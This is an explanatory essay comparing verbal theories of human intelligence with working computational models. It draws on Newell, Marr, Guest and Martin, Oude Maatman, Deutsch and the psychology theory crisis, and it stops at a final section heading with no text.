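# Testing theories of human intelligence with working models or with propositions

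## What a verbal theory is and what a working model is

Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have proposed many theories of how the human brain produces intelligence, including how people remember, recognise objects, understand sentences and choose between options. Many of these theories exist only as prose, sometimes with a diagram of boxes and arrows. Researchers disagree about how well anyone can understand or test such a theory before someone turns it into a working program.

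Guest and Martin, in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, argue that writing and running a program is often the only way to find out what one's own theory amounts to. Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, argues that formal modelling is neither necessary nor sufficient to make psychology's theories testable, and that it can make matters worse without strong verbal theorising. The two positions overlap, since Oude Maatman considers modelling a valuable tool and Guest and Martin accept that models cannot replace verbal theories. Oude Maatman also cites authors who take a harder line and see modelling as the only way forward for the field.

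### From words to a running program

A verbal theory is a set of propositions in ordinary language, sometimes with diagrams, with which researchers try to explain a phenomenon. The phenomenon may be an ability, a process, a type of event or a pattern in data. Oude Maatman requires the propositions to cohere logically. Guest and Martin look for stated or implied causal relations among them. One of their examples is classical conditioning, Pavlov's account of how an animal comes to respond to a signal that regularly precedes food.

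A framework is broader than a theory and names the parts of a system without specifying how they work. Guest and Martin's list of frameworks includes working memory, the idea of a limited store that holds material while a person uses it, and connectionism, which treats thinking as the activity of networks of simple units. A few frameworks exist as software, but having code does not guarantee that a framework can be tested. ACT-R, for example, is a programmed set of memory and decision components, and a researcher has to build a particular theory inside it before there is anything to test against data.

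A specification is the step between a verbal theory and code, and it states the theory exactly enough to program. It usually takes the form of mathematics, logic or pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), but Guest and Martin also accept flowcharts and even ordinary sentences, provided they are exact enough. An implementation is code that carries out a specification.

Guest and Martin take a deliberately trivial case through all three stages. A pizzeria offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. Stated in words, the theory is that the better offer is the one with more food. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but many people conclude that two pizzas must contain more food than one. When a Twitter account pointed out that the 18-inch pizza contains more than the two smaller ones combined, most replies expressed surprise or disbelief.

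The specification gives the amount of food in an order as

food = N × π × R²

where N is the number of pizzas and R the radius of each. A second rule picks the order with more food. Writing this down forces some decisions that the words left open. A pizza is now a circle and food is now area, so crust, ease of sharing and the risk of damage on the way home all drop out. The rule even settles ties, in favour of whichever order comes second.

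The implementation is a few lines of Python. Two 12-inch pizzas come to 2 × π × 6², or 226 square inches, and one 18-inch pizza comes to π × 9², or 254, which is an eighth more. Guest and Martin concede that anyone could do this sum on paper; the computer is there to make sure that everyone runs the same model. Most of the surprised readers had learned the area of a circle at school and would have said that they were comparing areas, but they were counting pizzas. Guest and Martin use the term "pizza problem" for this gap between the model people say they use and the one they apply.

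While coding, they also had to revise the specification. The first formula only works if all the pizzas in an order are the same size, so they replaced it with a sum that adds the area of each pizza separately. The new version can compare an 11-inch and a 13-inch pizza with one 18-inch pizza (228 square inches against 254). This revision changed the specification but not the verbal theory, and rewriting the sum as a loop would change only the code. Changing the theory requires a different claim, such as that a diner who mainly wants crust should compare circumferences. The two small pizzas are then the better choice, with 75 inches against 57.

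Even in this toy example, the printed program differs from the decision rule. The rule should return the better order, but the program reports whether the first order is larger, so its output is "False". The difference is harmless here, but in a large program it can be hard to tell which such details belong to the theory and which to the programming. Guest and Martin regard code as the most disposable part of the process, since few programming languages stay in fashion for more than a decade and some programs stop running within months.

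A formal model is any mathematical, logical or computational statement of a theory's structure, such as the area formula, whether or not it runs. A working model is an implemented model that runs and either performs the task or produces the behaviour that the theory's author wants to explain. The pizza program performs the task of finding the larger order, but it does not reproduce the behaviour of the people who got the answer wrong. To do that, a program would have to count pizzas.

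Oude Maatman distinguishes two uses of the phrase "computational modelling". In the narrow sense, it means rewriting a theory in a programming language. In the wider sense, it also includes a view of the mind, on which research consists of breaking human abilities down into algorithms and finding out how the brain carries them out. A psychologist can write a theory as a program without holding this view.

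### Models of data, and the vocabulary of testing

Nearly every psychologist already uses models of data. For example, a researcher might record what five hundred diners order and fit a regression, a statistical formula that relates their choices to price and hunger. The regression summarises how the choices varied, and the same standard method would work for votes or hospital visits. The pizza-counting program is a model of a theory, because it embodies a claim about how a diner arrives at a choice. Guest and Martin complain that psychologists often mistake models of data for models of theories.

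The philosopher Patrick Suppes made a similar distinction in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) describes his scheme, which separates models of the theory, models of the experiment and models of the data, and in which relating them takes work. A statistical test may give good grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that group A will be faster than group B, but it gives weaker grounds for rejecting the theory behind that hypothesis, for reasons that take a few more terms to explain.

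A free parameter is a number in a model that the theory doesn't specify and the researcher sets by fitting the data. The pizza model could have a free parameter w, the value a diner puts on an inch of crust relative to a square inch of pizza. If w is below 1.5, the model picks the large pizza, and if it is above 1.5, the two small ones. A researcher who may choose w after seeing a diner's order can fit either choice, and so learns nothing from that one order about whether diners weigh area against crust.

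An auxiliary assumption is not part of the theory, but the theory makes no prediction without it. To test whether diners choose the most food, one has to assume that they understood the sizes and were hungry enough to care. If they then order the two small pizzas, the theory may be false, or one of these assumptions may be. Philosophers call this holistic underdetermination. If diners order the large pizza, they behave as the most-food theory predicts, but they would do the same if they liked big pizzas or wanted only one box to carry. A successful prediction also supports every rival theory that makes the same prediction, which is called contrastive underdetermination. Oude Maatman stresses that it comes in degrees, since fewer rivals can match a precise prediction than a vague one.

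A test is risky when its predicted result would be improbable if the theory were false. One choice between two orders is not very risky, because a coin flip would match it half the time. Twenty such choices, all predicted in advance, would be much riskier, since coin flips would match them all only about once in a million attempts.

### Three levels at which to explain a mind

People who ask for "a model" of a mental ability do not always want the same thing. The usual way to distinguish their requests comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

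At the top level the question is what the machine computes, and why. It adds. It adds, and does not multiply, because of what shoppers expect of a bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
- Paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together.
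- Returning an item for a refund brings the spending on it back to zero.

These four rules are laws of addition stated in terms of shopping, and Marr took it as a theorem that they define addition. Strictly, they do not, because a register that cubed each price, summed the cubes and took the cube root would also obey all four. Adding a fifth rule, that any number of one-cent items costs that number of cents, fixes the problem. This does not affect Marr's main point that one can argue about what a device ought to compute, and be right or wrong, without mentioning its parts.

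The middle level is how the machine represents the numbers and what procedure it follows. A register might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost column first and carry. It could instead use binary numerals and a procedure suited to them. The bottom level is the physical device. A child using a pencil may follow the same procedure as a register using transistors, even though the materials are very different.

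Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of them. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb is mainly a matter of the eye's physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Some circuit with two stable states presumably underlies the flipping, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't also mention that the drawing fits two different solid shapes.

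Someone who asks for a model of intelligence may want an exact account of the task, a procedure for doing it, or a system built from simulated nerve cells. An equation can provide the first without ever running, and most psychological programs provide the second. Spaun, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a system of spiking neurons that can carry out a diverse range of cognitive tasks, goes some way toward the third. ACT-R is a procedural model with links to the other two kinds. Providing one of these does not automatically provide the others. For example, knowing that someone always picks the option with the highest expected value does not show whether they calculate and compare the values or imagine a few possible outcomes and average them.

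"Implementation" has two meanings. For Guest and Martin, the implementation of a theory is normally code, while Marr's implementation level is the physical hardware. A program can therefore implement a theory of memory in Guest and Martin's sense and contain no claim about neurons.

Some philosophers of neuroscience, known as mechanists, do not accept the separation of levels. They treat the levels as simplified descriptions of a single mechanism, and want explanations that show, at several levels together, how its organised parts produce an ability. They are likely to find an account of the task alone incomplete, however exact it is.

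### Sentences, families of models, and programs

Philosophers of science disagree about what a theory is, and the answer might seem to settle whether a theory has to be a model that runs. On the older, syntactic view, a theory is a set of sentences, ideally axioms in formal logic, plus sentences that tie its terms to observation, such as one stating that a symbol stands for what a properly calibrated thermometer shows. On the semantic view, a theory is a family of mathematical models, and sentences are one of several ways to specify that family.

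In logic, a model of a set of sentences is a structure that makes them all true. For example, consider three axioms: any two points lie on exactly one common line, any two lines meet at exactly one point, and there are four points, no three of which lie on the same line. A figure with seven points and seven lines satisfies all three, so it is a model of the axioms even though it doesn't do anything. Thomson-Jones (2012) distinguishes this kind of model from the kind that represents some part of the world, as a model aeroplane does. A working model of memory is of the second kind. Thomson-Jones acknowledges that he has not yet worked out where computer models fit in his scheme.

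Neither view of theories settles whether a theory must be a program. A theory written as a program fits both, since one can describe the program in sentences or treat the set of its possible runs as a family of structures. A theory that nobody has programmed can fit both equally well. Hans Hermes axiomatised Newtonian mechanics in predicate logic, Suppes and his colleagues did it in set theory, and neither version is a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two views are also normative, in that what nobody can put into axioms, or into mathematics, does not count as theory. Applied strictly, that standard would disqualify much of psychology for being inexact, but not for failing to run as a program. A third, pragmatic view does not exclude verbal theories, since it counts analogies, skills and practices as parts of a theory and holds that mathematics is neither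 necessary nor sufficient for one.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have often used "model" more freely than any of these philosophers. Yorick Wilks, who built language-understanding programs in the 1970s, objected to this in an essay that Partridge (1990) reprinted as *One small head*. He complained that too much new work in AI was immediately put forward as a new model of the human brain or of human behaviour, and he wanted researchers to describe what their programs were really about. In *Methodology in AI and Natural Language Understanding*, he called his own field engineering, not science. He argued that the only final test of a language system is whether it does its job, and that agreement with every known experiment on human reaction times would not count in its favour. If Wilks is right about that, a program may also do its job perfectly without being a model of anyone's mind,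 unless someone has stated which theory of the mind it carries out.

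## The case for requiring a working model

Allen Newell, who worked in both psychology and artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University, made an influential case for complete working models. He made it at a symposium where his job was to comment on papers by several leading experimental psychologists. Newell (1972), in *You Can’t Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, wrote that half of him was delighted with their work. The other half was distressed, because he could not see how it would ever add up to a science of the mind. (Later authors usually date the paper to 1973.)

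### Results that do not accumulate

Newell took a few minutes to write down 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, including only those that had led to at least one follow-up study. They ranged from the Moon illusion to how quickly people lose items from short-term memory when another task interrupts them. Psychologists mostly tried to explain such phenomena by asking either-or questions, and Newell listed 24 of them. Do memories fade with time, or do other memories interfere with them? Do people process information one item at a time or several at once? Is there a single memory store, or are there separate ones for the short and long term?

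Newell compared this with the game of twenty questions, in which a player identifies an unknown object by asking yes-or-no questions. Twenty reliable answers can pick out one object from about a million. He complained that psychologists rarely got a reliable answer. Old questions stayed open, and with time "matters simply become muddier and muddier". He imagined thirty more years of the same work, with another hundred phenomena and forty more either-or questions, and could not convince himself that the results would fit together.

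Newell found an example in a new issue of *Science* while he was preparing his comments. When people hear three items in the left ear and three others in the right at the same time, they find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then the other than to report them pair by pair. In the 1950s, Donald Broadbent had attributed this to the time it takes to switch between the ears, and hundreds of papers had followed. The new article, by Wingfield and Byrnes, proposed that the order of report matters only because it changes how long each item has to be held in memory. Newell did not judge whether they were right, but he was confident that their article would not settle the question.

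Newell was giving an expert's impression. He called his picture a caricature and did not count how many either-or questions psychologists had settled. He did not object to the experiments themselves, since he hoped the list of phenomena would double within ten years. Guest and Martin give a more recent example of the same problem. Researchers have collected data on cognitive training for about a century and still do not agree that it works. But a very small effect could also produce a century of mixed results, with or without a model.

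### What the experiments left out

Newell thought that to predict what a person will do in an experiment, one has to know the person's goal, the structure of the task and the fixed features of human mental machinery. These narrow down the methods the person could be using. But people can do the same task by very different methods, and an experimenter who doesn't know which one a person chose may misread the data.

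Averages are especially likely to mislead. Suppose ten people each learn a rule all at once, the first person on trial one, the second on trial two, and so on. The group's average score climbs smoothly from 10% to 100%, although nobody learned gradually. David Klahr narrowly avoided a similar mistake in one of the symposium papers. He was studying how quickly people can tell the number of dots in a very small group, and at one stage his data showed that each extra dot added 66 milliseconds. When he excluded trials with eye movements and looked at a single person, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds.

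The deeper problem, according to Newell, was that psychologists' theories lacked a control structure, meaning whatever decides which operation comes next. For example, suppose someone has memorised six digits and has to say whether 7 is among them. Two operations are enough: fetch a digit, and compare it with 7. But the person could stop at the first match or could check all six digits before answering. If 7 is on the list, stopping early takes 3.5 comparisons on average, while the full check always takes six. A theory that mentions only fetching and comparing does not predict either number. (Whether people stop early in such searches was one of Newell's 24 questions.)

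Newell's main example was the memory model that Atkinson and Shiffrin published in 1968, which he admired. It described the memory stores precisely enough to fit numerical data from several tasks, but it had no control structure, so Atkinson and Shiffrin had to put together a separate model for each task. Newell argued that without a control structure, someone can always suggest another way people might have done a task, so the theoretical issues stay open.

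Newell also complained that psychologists carried forward only a rough verbal summary of each experiment, such as "there are two memory stores". This made it hard to notice when the details of two studies conflicted. It also allowed Wingfield and Byrnes to challenge a large body of work with a single result. Newell wanted to require anyone who challenged one part of a pattern of results to account for a substantial part of the whole pattern.

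### Newell's remedies and Simon's reply

Newell proposed three ways forward, and researchers could combine them.

The first was to build complete processing models. Several speakers at the symposium had drawn flow diagrams of the stages in a task, but these cannot perform the task, and Newell thought the diagrams left too much unspecified. The model would also need a control structure that was plausible for humans. The only candidate he knew of was the production system, a set of if-then rules that act on the contents of memory. For example, if the goal is to add two digits and their sum is in memory, the system writes the sum down. Within such a system, finding out how a person does a task is like finding a program for it. Each candidate program implies a definite amount of time and memory, which experimenters can check.

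The second remedy was to pick one complex task and explain all of it. Newell suggested chess, which involves perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning, though he said that almost any complex task would do. He knew of no complete success. His partial examples included Donald Dansereau's model of mental multiplication, whose numerical settings came from separate small experiments.

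The third remedy was to keep the many small laboratory tasks but write a single program that could do them all, starting from the instructions given to human subjects. A variant was to write a program that could take a standard intelligence test. Newell spent much of his later career on this remedy. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he presented his program Soar as a unified theory of cognition and worked on it until he died in 1992. In the symposium paper, he had chosen 1992, the year he expected to retire, as the time to check whether the game of twenty questions had revealed the structure of the mind.

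William Chase and Herbert Simon had a theory of how chess masters come to perceive positions better than weaker players. Newell replied that this did not yet explain why masters play better. One could add that each familiar pattern brings a suitable move to mind, but Newell did not think their theory was evidence for this. He thought someone would have to build a program that chose moves this way "and see if it plays as prescribed".

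Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, said at another symposium six years later that there was a way to win the game of twenty questions. He still thought psychologists needed programs. In the early 1990s he described his own approach as writing programs that do the same tasks as human subjects and predict the course of their behaviour. He was content, though, with what he called models of middle range, such as one program for problem solving and another for learning verbal material. Newell's third remedy was a single program that would do everything, but Simon thought that several narrower ones could already explain a good deal.

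Simon also drew a bolder conclusion from such programs. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote a 1992 passage in which he claimed that researchers already knew how people devise strategies, and even how they acquire language and make scientific discoveries, because there were programs that did these things "in humanoid ways". This comes close to saying that a program which performs in a humanlike way is enough to explain an ability. The case for requiring working models does not depend on that claim. It holds only that nobody has explained an ability until they have a working program.

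### Grading theories by what they can do

Newell also complained that psychologists seldom asked whether a mind built to their theory could function. A theory of short-term memory might correctly predict which words people recall from a list, yet imply that nobody could follow the plot of a story. In 1980 and 1990 he published two overlapping lists of 13 criteria that a theory of the whole mind would have to meet. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who develop ACT-R, condensed these into 12 criteria they called the Newell Test.

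They applied it to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, whose networks learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. The grades describe both as they stood in 2003.

| Criterion | What it asks of the theory | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it learn almost any task, with human-like lapses? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
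| Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour serve its needs in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Does it still work well as its knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
| Dynamic behaviour | Can it cope with a changing, unpredictable world? | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Can it draw inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Could it take a test of language proficiency? | Better | Worse |
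| Consciousness | Does it explain what self-awareness does? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it cover the variety of human learning? | Better | Better |
| Development | Does it explain how abilities unfold in childhood? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it relate to how the mind evolved? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts correspond to brain processes? | Best | Worse |

ACT-R earns a good grade on timing because it assigns a duration to each step. It needs at least a tenth of a second to respond to a signal by pressing a button. Connectionist modellers often had to choose a fairly arbitrary formula to turn a network's activity into a reaction time. ACT-R is also more flexible, since it can in principle carry out almost any procedure, while most connectionist models could do only one task. But ACT-R also forgets. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs,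 it makes mistakes where it has to recall several goals, as people do.

The table cannot show which theory is better. Anderson and Lebiere graded each theory relative to its own record, so a "better" in both columns does not mean that the two are equally good. They also fixed the distribution in advance, giving each theory one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", so even a hopeless theory would receive the same set of grades. They wanted to show each theory's supporters where it needed work, and they conceded that there was no good measure for the criteria of development and evolution.

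They also did not regard the ability to do the tasks as sufficient, because a system could meet all twelve criteria and still work quite differently from a human mind. Their example was IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, which they did not propose as a theory of human chess. They did want such a theory to be able to play chess, "at least in principle, if not in practice". This qualification makes their requirement weaker than Newell's, since he had wanted Chase and Simon to produce a program and watch it play.

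### Deutsch's test

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a simple test: "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it." He applies it to claims to have explained consciousness "or any other computational task", so it covers most of what psychologists would call mental abilities.

Deutsch's line circulates in two versions. *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) gives the wording in its title as a quotation from page 154 of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. On his website, Deutsch writes "If you haven't programmed it, you haven't understood it" and cites the same page, without explaining the difference. The stricter "haven't programmed" version can fairly be attributed to him, because the website is the most direct evidence of how he wants to state the test. Since he cites the book for it, he presumably regards the two as the same test.

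The "can't" and "haven't" versions differ if taken literally. A researcher who has worked out an exact specification of how people add numbers, but has not yet written any code, passes the "can't" version because she could write the program. She fails the "haven't" version until she does. The "haven't" version also fits badly with page 163 of the book, where Deutsch writes that nobody understands how creativity works and that once someone does, "programming it will not be difficult". If programming comes after understanding, then for a time, perhaps a short one, someone will have understood creativity without having programmed it.

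The two versions are easier to reconcile if they serve different purposes. On the "can't" version, understanding involves knowing enough to write the program. The "haven't" version is a rule for outsiders, who cannot see whether a claimant knows enough and should wait for the program. Deutsch introduces the line as a test for judging claims, which favours this reading. On either version, a program is necessary but not sufficient, since someone can copy working code without understanding it. AI systems that learn a skill from data raise a related problem, because their makers programmed the learning rather than the skill.

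### From a theory to data and back

Newell and Deutsch say little about how a programmed theory should connect with ordinary experiments. Guest and Martin describe this connection as a path of six steps: framework, theory, specification, implementation, hypothesis and data. They argue that what a result can explain depends on the steps a researcher took to reach it, just as the distance between two cities may be 100 km by road and 150 km by rail. In their view, most psychologists go more or less directly from a framework to a hypothesis and leave the theory, specification and implementation partly or wholly implicit.

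Researchers may go back up the path at any time, but when something violates their expectations, they have to go up and fix the cause before they continue down. Suppose a model of vision has more trouble sorting striped objects than plain ones. If the theory rules this out, the program or the specification contains a mistake, or the theory is too loosely stated. If the theory allows it and nobody has checked whether people have the same trouble, the researchers have a new hypothesis to test. If they test it and people do not have the trouble, they have to return to the theory and work out what is wrong with it. They may not invent a hypothesis that fits the data and present it as though they had held it all along.

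The rule allows researchers to theorise after seeing data. Guest and Martin's example is the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied the bullet holes in military planes that had returned from combat. He realised that the pattern of holes reflected which planes had survived, and built a model that explained it. Wald used the data to develop a theory, whereas a researcher who only swaps one hypothesis for another does not.

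Modellers say that working through the middle steps has several benefits. One is exact deduction, as the two-ear experiment shows. Suppose the three pairs of items arrive one second apart, and the listener reports one item per second, starting a second after the last pair. Reporting ear by ear, the listener holds three items for 3 seconds each and three for 6 seconds. Reporting pair by pair, the waits are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 seconds. The average wait is 4.5 seconds in both cases, so the claim that people are more likely to forget items that wait longer does not by itself predict which order is easier. If an item's chance of survival falls by a fifth every second, people recall 38.7% of items ear by ear and 37.5% pair by pair, which correctly makes ear by ear the easier order. If it instead falls by the same number of percentage points every second, recall is equal in the two orders. The explanation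 therefore depends on the shape of the forgetting curve, which few people would notice from the verbal version.

The memory researcher Douglas Hintzman argued in the early 1990s that people are poor at working out in their heads how several interacting processes will behave. Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky later added that scientists have the same limits in reasoning as everyone else, and that two of them can discuss a verbal theory without noticing that they understand it differently. If the theory is written as a program, they can run it and compare the result with what each of them expected. They may also find consequences that neither had foreseen.

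Supporters also say that a working model makes a theory's assumptions explicit. The modeller Paul Smaldino defends deliberately oversimplified models, arguing that verbal theories often seem richer only because they are vague. Guest and Martin want psychologists to publish "open theory" alongside open data, so that critics can see each assumption, replace one and rerun the model. They also expect modelling to bring clearer falsifiable predictions, fewer experiments on hypotheses that existing knowledge makes implausible, and a formal way to compare two theories that both fit the present data. In *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers*, Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues (2021) argue that formal theories also improve measurement and make it easier for researchers to build theories together.

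These are mostly reasons to expect modelling to help, and there is less evidence that it has. Guest and Martin note that failed replications have occurred mainly in areas of psychology with little formal modelling. This suggests that modelling helps, but those areas also differ from others in what they study and how they measure it, so the lack of models may not be the cause. Newell's evidence was that artificial intelligence did seem to make cumulative progress, as new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. This shows that programs gained abilities, but not that researchers learned more about how people do the same things.

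Guest and Martin's path is itself, as they say, a verbal and pictorial model. They have not programmed it, but readers can still understand and criticise it. They do not demand a program from everyone, and they accept that a study need not contain an explicit model, although they think every study relies on an implicit one. They would accept a division of labour like that in physics, in which some psychologists publish models without new data, or large collaborations that include modelling. They warn against a future in which psychologists go on playing twenty questions.

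### The argument step by step

Newell, Deutsch, and Guest and Martin do not set out a single shared argument, but most of what they say fits the following one.

1. A theory of how people perform a task claims that certain processes, working together, are enough to produce the performance.
2. Whether they are enough depends on details, such as the order of operations, that prose theories usually leave open.
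3. People cannot reliably work out in their heads what many interacting processes will do.
4. Writing and running a program forces someone to settle the details, and shows what follows from them.
5. Nothing short of a running program does this reliably.

Conclusion: until someone has built a working model, nobody knows whether the theory explains the performance.

Premise 1 is true of theories about abilities, such as playing chess, but not of every claim in psychology. For example, someone who claims that an interruption makes people forget faster has not said what is enough to produce memory. Newell's point about control structure and cases like the two-ear calculation support Premises 2 and 3 well.

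Premise 4 is mostly right, but much depends on who supplies the details. If the programmer fills a gap in the theory with a guess, a successful run supports the theory and the guess together, and the program may have succeeded because of the guess.

Premise 5 is the weakest. The two-ear calculation can be done with a pencil, and Guest and Martin concede the same about their pizza example. An exact specification is often enough for a simple theory. Running a program is necessary when a theory involves too many interactions to calculate by hand, as is probably true of any serious theory of how people play chess or understand language. The argument therefore supports requiring exact specifications for a wide range of theories and working models for the complicated ones.

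The most modest version of the requirement is that psychologists should not accept a theory as the explanation of an ability until a model based on it can exercise that ability. Newell makes this claim in his comment on chess, and the argument supports this version best. People could still propose verbal theories, run experiments on them and reject them without a working model.

A verbal theory may be exact enough to fail a test even when it is too loose for passing one to count much in its favour. At the symposium, Newell himself told Michael Posner, who had used experiments to study how people encode what they see and hear, that he seemed to have "knocked out one particular simple view". Posner had done so without a complete program. This counts against the stronger claim that nobody can test a theory without a working model. Guest and Martin come close to that claim when they write that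 "theory needs formalisation to be evaluated" and that only computational modelling can provide it.

Deutsch makes the strongest claim, which is that we don't understand something unless we can program it. In Naval's *If You Can't Program It, You Haven't Understood It*, Brett Hall applies this test to evolution by natural selection as well as to general intelligence. Programmers have long had "evolutionary algorithms", but Hall says that these do not reproduce what natural selection does, because nobody can yet create artificial creatures that keep evolving as living things have. He concludes that much about evolution is still unknown. Yet biologists have tested the theory of natural selection for well over a century, and they accept it. Anyone who adopts Deutsch's test must therefore accept that scientists can test a theory thoroughly, and have good reason to accept it, before they understand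 it in Deutsch's sense.

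## The case for theories stated in propositions

Many psychologists who defend verbal theories agree with Newell that the field's results do not build on one another, but disagree with him about why. Oude Maatman, who makes the fullest case for their side, thinks psychological theories are weak because they are vague about what they refer to in the world, and that turning them into equations or code can leave them just as vague.

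### The theory crisis

In the 2010s, psychologists found that many published results failed to replicate when other laboratories repeated the experiments. At first they mostly blamed incentives, statistics and methods. Then in 2019 Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky argued that weak theories were also at fault, and psychologists began to talk about a "theory crisis".

Oberauer and Lewandowsky called a theory weak if it does not strongly imply any particular result. To derive a prediction from it, a researcher has to add many auxiliary assumptions, often unchecked, about the design, measurements and statistics. If the predicted effect does not appear, the researcher can give up one of these assumptions and keep the theory. Almost any theory can survive this way, and its supporters have little reason to improve it. Eronen and Bringmann (2021) point out in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*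 that one handbook lists 83 theories of behaviour change. They think it safe to assume that nobody has decisively refuted any of them and that none is universally accepted.

Oberauer and Lewandowsky recommend formal models as a way to fix weak theories. Oude Maatman agrees with most of their account of the problem, but he objects that they describe what weak theories fail to do without identifying what makes them weak. He argues that until someone finds the cause, there is no reason to be confident that formal models will solve the problem.

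### Why neither success nor failure settles much

Eronen and Bringmann's main example is ego depletion. According to the original theory, every act of self-control uses up some of a limited supply. People who have just resisted a plate of cookies should therefore do worse on a difficult puzzle. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the theory. In 2016, a group of laboratories ran a joint replication, following a plan they had registered in advance, and found an average effect close to zero (0.04 standard deviations).

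Even a large effect would not have shown that self-control runs on a limited supply, because people might do worse on the puzzle after losing motivation or shifting their attention to other things. Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed a theory of this kind in 2012, and it predicts the same drop in performance, which makes this a case of contrastive underdetermination.

The failure is also hard to interpret, because of holistic underdetermination. Nobody had validated the tasks that were supposed to use up self-control. In one of the most popular, people cross out letters in a text according to complicated rules. When Wimmer and colleagues tested this task in 2019, they found no evidence that it affected self-control. A defender of ego depletion can therefore reply that experiments with this task never depleted anyone's self-control. But then any earlier successes with the same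 task no longer count in the theory's favour.

Oude Maatman stresses this last point. He writes that if he tried to measure the brightness of the stars by looking at the Christmas lights on his ceiling, astronomers should ignore the result even if it happened to be right.

Researchers can reduce contrastive underdetermination by making precise predictions. They can reduce the holistic kind by leaving fewer assumptions to blame for a failed prediction, for example by validating their instruments and checking that a manipulation did what they intended. Oude Maatman also suggests, more ambitiously, that a theory should specify what can and cannot influence the phenomenon. If an influence the theory left out then spoils a prediction, its supporters cannot use that influence as an excuse, because the omission is an error in the theory. He admits that this is difficult.

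### What an equation leaves open

Oude Maatman traces both problems to a lack of specificity, above all about what a theory's terms refer to. One of his examples is stress, which a researcher could define as a bodily state or as a feeling. On the first definition, the level of the hormone cortisol is a direct measure of stress, but on the second it is an indirect measure at best. The two definitions also require different experiments. A researcher who takes stress to be a bodily state could induce it by injecting cortisol, while one who takes it to be a feeling would first want to rule out that the injected person was in some other, stronger state of mind. Until a theorist defines stress, nobody knows which of these experiments would test the theory.

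Writing a theory as equations does not show which assumption is wrong when a prediction fails. Suppose someone formalises ego depletion by saying that self-control starts at 100 units, resisting the cookies uses 30, and the supply recovers by 5 units a minute. The model predicts that people will be back to normal after six minutes, which is much more exact than anything in the verbal theory. But if they still do badly on the puzzle after ten minutes, resisting the cookies may have used more than 50 units, or the puzzle may have been measuring boredom. The model cannot show which explanation is right, because nothing in it ties a "unit" to anything in a person.

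Oude Maatman argues that formal modelling is not sufficient, mainly because formalising a theory fixes how its variables relate to each other but not what they stand for, how to measure them, or what else might interfere with an experiment. He says researchers remove meaning on purpose when they formalise a theory, since a bare structure is easier to check. He worries that this draws their attention towards the mathematics and away from the measurements. Eronen and Bringmann give the example of memetics, which treats ideas and habits as "memes" that spread and compete somewhat as genes do. Some of its models have a clear mathematical structure, but the concept of a meme remains poorly defined.

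Oude Maatman thinks formalising too early can even make matters worse. A crude test may be good enough to show whether people do worse after resisting cookies, but not whether they do exactly 12% worse. Without an instrument accurate enough to measure the difference, researchers can easily blame the instrument when the exact prediction fails.

Robinaugh and colleagues, who favour formal models, recognise this difficulty and propose formalising the measurement as well. In the ego-depletion example, the modeller would have to write down how a person's puzzle score depends on self-control, and whether it also depends on boredom. Oude Maatman agrees that this would expose hidden assumptions, but objects that it would not improve the instrument. He is right, but the exercise seems more useful than he allows, because someone who has to write an equation for the puzzle score will find it hard to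 overlook that nobody has checked what the puzzle measures.

Linking concepts to measures is harder for some theories than for others. Nobody can observe stress or self-control directly, so a test of a theory about either depends on how well the measure captures the concept. A theory of how people choose chess moves is easier to test, because researchers can observe the moves and compare them with a program's. They would still have to decide which steps in the program correspond to steps in a player's thinking.

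### The theory under test and the theory behind it

In Oude Maatman's terms, "theory1" is the theory under test, such as ego depletion. "Theory2" is everything else researchers rely on to derive a prediction from theory1 and design the experiment, including their statistics, theories of measurement and ideas about what a cause is. It also includes assumptions that nobody would normally write down. For example, researchers who use chocolate as a reward assume that everyone likes it.

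Researchers with different background assumptions about what a mind is can disagree about whether the same data bears on a theory. Those who think of the mind as a kind of computer look for procedures that turn inputs into outputs. Some supporters of embodied cognition, who stress the role of the body and its surroundings, reject all talk of mental representations. A researcher who changes sides may have to reassess all the earlier evidence.

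A formal model normally covers only the theory under test, not its background assumptions. Oude Maatman thinks that formalising many of these assumptions would lose information, and that some cannot be formalised at all. For example, experimental psychologists differ widely in how they treat participants and try to motivate them, which may affect the results. He adds that modelling has background assumptions of its own. A mathematical model of stress assumes that stress is a quantity, which some critics doubt. Modellers can avoid this assumption by using logic or a causal diagram instead of numbers.

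It is less clear what psychologists should do about this. Oude Maatman concedes that the background assumptions are hard to identify, and since they may include assumptions about space and time, nobody could state them all. It would be more realistic to ask psychologists to state the assumptions that are most likely to be wrong and that would change the conclusion if they were, whether the theory is verbal or a program.

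### Whether the words have to come first

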